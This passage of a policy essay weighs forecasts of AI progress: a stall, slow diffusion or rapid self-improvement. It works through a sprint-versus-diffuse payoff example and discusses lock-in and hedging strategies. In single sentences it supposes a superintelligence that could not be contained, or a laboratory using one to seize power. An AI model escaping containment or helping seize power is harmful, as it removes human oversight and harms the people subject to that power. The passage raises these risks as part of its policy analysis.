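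Kapoor and Narayanan also see less reason for countries to race. Countries competed to build nuclear weapons, but there was no comparable race in nuclear power, because an accident mainly harms the country that runs the reactor. Kapoor and Narayanan expect most accidents with AI products to be local too. They point out that Waymo, the most careful of four companies developing self-driving cars, became the most successful, while Cruise lost its licence after a worse safety record and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Four companies are a small sample, and people can easily see who is to blame for a car crash. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that competition has probably made companies less careful in social media, where harm is harder to trace.

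Their strategy is to help organisations adopt AI, regulate it sector by sector, and build resilience, meaning the ability to limit damage when something goes wrong. They explicitly leave out military AI, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use their forecast against the argument for dominance.

### A stall or a change of method

AI has been through several "winters", periods when progress disappointed and funding fell sharply. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) uses a model of how innovations spread through networks to argue that the spread of AI could lead to chaotic cycles of boom and bust.

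Progress can also stop because further improvement is no longer worth the expense. In June 2024 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that developers might be able to make language models 100 times larger, or might already have reached the end of useful growth. They cited earlier slowdowns in processors, whose makers stopped competing on clock speed in the 2000s, and in aircraft. The SR-71 Blackbird set a speed record in 1976 that still stands, but airlines came to care more about fuel efficiency than speed.

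If AI progress stalled, a company six months behind the leader would catch up in about six months at its existing pace. The leader's chips and models would still be useful, and companies would shift to competing on price and service.

A change of method could be worse for the leader because it could make today's assets less valuable. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on chips that should earn back their cost evenly over five years. After two years, a new method halves what the chips are worth. The company still has $60 billion to recover and loses $30 billion of it, while a rival that waited can buy equipment designed for the new method.

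This forecast supports funding several lines of research, spreading large purchases over time, and favouring assets that keep their value whatever happens, such as power lines and trained engineers. But a new method does not always overturn the ranking. OpenAI, already an established leader, introduced reasoning models, a new method, in 2024. Existing chips remained useful, but DeepSeek followed with its own reasoning model only about four months later.

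### What the evidence separates

The forecast that AI progress would stall immediately now looks wrong. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Software has changed just as quickly. Jarred Sumner describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) how one engineer supervising Claude moved a program of about 535,000 lines to another programming language in 11 days.

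These gains could still be narrower than they look. A computer can check a proof or test a program, so AI can make many attempts and learn from the ones that work. In 2024 Kapoor and Narayanan thought this kind of learning, which AI had used to master the board game Go, might also work for programming but not for open-ended tasks such as translation. Progress could therefore slow in work that has no clear test of success while it continues in mathematics.

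The economic figures are far less dramatic. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, which is at the low end of the range for the past two years. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, but this measures spending on AI rather than what people achieve with it.

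Weak productivity growth fits all three forecasts. One would expect it if AI spreads slowly or is about to disappoint. But Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, describes a possible stage with "a data center full of superintelligences in a world which is otherwise unchanged". On that view, productivity would rise only after the decisive breakthrough, so the weak figures neither refute nor support the forecast of rapid self-improvement.

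The arithmetic also explains why early gains are hard to see. Narayanan's talk slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, estimate that people use AI in 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Even at the top of that range, making those hours 25% more productive would raise total output by only 0.9%. Use has probably grown since then, but it would have to grow a great deal to be noticeable in national statistics.

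People can take up AI quickly without organisations integrating it deeply. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds the evidence on organisational integration more mixed. Changing how a bank approves loans, for example, takes longer than opening an account because it involves lawyers, regulators and staff.

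METR's estimate of faster research favours the forecast of rapid self-improvement and is hard to reconcile with a stall. It also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's view, from September 2025, that the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, but not their main claim, which is about what happens outside the laboratory.

That claim will face a harder test if the multiplier rises from 1.7 to 4 and then towards 25. Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong if drug trials, factories and government offices also speed up within a year or two. Otherwise, even a very large lead in models will be worth much less than the scenario implies. The two also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Researchers can test both predictions without waiting for superintelligence.

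Amadori and colleagues quote an old pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". At the end of 2026, Chinese companies were still only months behind US ones. The prediction was about later generations of models, so it could still come true, but the gap has not grown as it would need to for that to happen.

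### A worked decision

A simple example with invented payoffs shows how the choice of strategy depends on the forecast. A government can sprint, putting its money and political effort into reaching the most advanced AI first, or diffuse, focusing on getting AI used well across the economy.

| | Rapid self-improvement | No rapid self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 10 | 2 |
| Diffuse | 3 | 8 |

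If p is the probability of rapid self-improvement, the average payoffs are:

sprint: 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p

diffuse: 3p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 5p

Sprinting is better when 2 + 8p is greater than 8 − 5p, which means that p must exceed 6/13, or about 46%.

This calculation assumes that a successful sprint is safe. RAND (2026) argues that the value of AI depends on how much of the benefit remains after accidents, misuse and wider disruption. Suppose that sprinting into rapid self-improvement brings a 30% chance of a disaster that the government scores at −10. The payoff of 10 then falls to an average of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. The average payoff from sprinting becomes 2 + 2p, and p must exceed 6/7, or about 86%, for sprinting to be the better choice.

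An official who puts the probability at 60% should therefore sprint in the first case and diffuse in the second. The risk of an accident can matter more than whether superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, although most public debate is about when it will arrive.

The example leaves out a lot. Another country could cause the disaster, so diffusing may not be safe either. If the payoff of 3 drops to 0 as a result, the threshold for sprinting falls from 86% to 60%. A rival may also respond to a sprint by racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn, which would lower the payoffs in the top row. The example has no column for a stall, which would probably hurt the sprinter more. It also omits the option of combining sprinting and diffusing, which governments can do.

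Kapoor and Narayanan have a more basic objection to such calculations. Insurers can estimate the probability of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the cards. Nobody has comparable records or an exact model for superintelligence, so estimates of p are personal judgements that differ enormously. This is a good reason not to base policy on a figure such as 46%. But a government that refuses to estimate p still has to choose, and its choice will imply some view of the odds. The example helps show which assumptions would change the decision.

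### Decisions that are hard to reverse

The example also leaves out the option of waiting to learn more. Suppose p is 50%. Without the accident risk, sprinting now is worth 6 on average and diffusing is worth 5.5. If the government could diffuse for a year, find out which forecast was right and then pick the better strategy with no loss in payoff, it would average 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9.

A late sprint is less likely to succeed than an early one. If it is worth 7 instead of 10, waiting still averages 7.5 and is the best choice, but if it is worth less than 4, the government should sprint at once. The benefit of being able to decide later, which economists call option value, also depends on learning something in the meantime. In less than two years, the AI 2027 forecasters moved their dates several years later and then earlier again, so a year of waiting might leave the government just as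 uncertain.

Option value is a reason to be especially careful with irreversible steps. A company cannot recall a model's parameters once thousands of people have downloaded them. If American export controls help China build a complete chip industry, lifting the controls will not make that industry disappear. Building large data centres is somewhat easier to reverse, since their owners can use them for other work, though perhaps at a loss.

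Rules can be just as hard to undo. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that regulation can fix categories too early. A law might classify all AI in hiring or insurance as high-risk, even though one system decides who gets a job and another only turns scanned forms into text. Companies then organise around those categories, which gives them a reason to resist changes to the law. A lack of rules can also be hard to reverse, because if a few companies become very powerful before a government regulates them, they can oppose regulation more effectively.

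The most serious kind of lock-in concerns values. Amadori and colleagues describe the fear that a state with a decisive advantage could maintain its world order indefinitely. AI surveillance could also help it suppress opposition at home. Past empires lost power through rebellion, foreign competition or their own mistakes, but a government with obedient superintelligence might be able to prevent all three.

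This affects step 4 of the argument, that the leader's rules would be better than its rival's. Aschenbrenner trusts democracies because they can correct their mistakes. Permanent dominance would remove some of the pressures to do so, such as competition from other countries. So even a country with better values than its rival today could do great harm by making those values permanent. A sensible test of any plan for dominance is whether later generations and people in other countries could still change the result.

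A company could also entrench its own values, even without superintelligence. Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* (2026) that AI firms could set technical and safety standards before governments act, and could cut weaker states off from models in a dispute over tax or regulation. If most schools and courts in a country relied on one company's model, that company's decisions about what the model refuses to discuss would affect many people who never agreed to them.

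### Strategies for an unknown path

Segal, of the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if current trends continue, but he doesn't assume it will. He therefore wants the United States to prepare for an uncertain distribution of AI power among states and companies. He mainly advises building strong, predictable relations with the leading laboratories and regulating in ways that support innovation. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while American forces were using Anthropic's model in Iran. Segal thinks politicising the relationship in this way slows innovation and makes foreigners trust American technology less.

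This part of Segal's advice is sound because predictable treatment would help in all three forecasts and has few drawbacks. The advice is less adequate for the future he fears most, in which a laboratory with superintelligence could seize power. A government would then need enough expertise and legal authority to stop the laboratory, and good relations would not provide either.

Paul Scharre's chapter *The AGI Moment* (2026) also concerns strategy for an uncertain future. Rendall and colleagues cite it for the point that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production before they change anything. If that is right, an army that takes eight years to buy a new drone gains little from a six-month lead in models. Faster procurement would be useful whether or not AI improves very quickly.

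Several groups recommend testing policies against more than one future. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes five scenarios, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, so that governments can see which plans would work in all of them. RAND distinguishes five races, including races to develop AGI, gain military power from AI and adopt AI across the economy. A country can lead in one and trail in another, so a strategy devoted entirely to AGI relies on one forecast.

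Kapoor and Narayanan use the term "no regret" policies for measures that help however AI develops. Their examples include early warning systems, whistleblower protections, better technical expertise in government and the use of AI to find software flaws before attackers do. But for some choices, no compromise is safe in every future. Open-weight models make it harder for a few companies to control AI, which is good if AI is a normal technology, but they could make a dangerous superintelligence impossible to contain. Kapoor and Narayanan would cautiously support open models for now and be ready to change course.

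The main objection to hedging is that it may forfeit the lead. If small gaps widen once AI speeds up its own research, as the threshold version of the argument assumes, a government that waited for clear proof would act too late. In the example above, a late sprint would then be worth less than 4. The proof may also be hidden. AI 2027 predicts that during an intelligence explosion, companies will release few new models and use their computing power for research instead.

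The objection is strong against a government that does nothing while it waits, but weaker against one that keeps buying chips, expands its power supply and protects its best models from theft, since these steps would make a late sprint more likely to succeed. The government would also need to notice the acceleration early. Evaluators inside the companies could see the research multiplier rising within weeks, whereas officials who relied on productivity statistics might not learn of it until after the lead had been decided.
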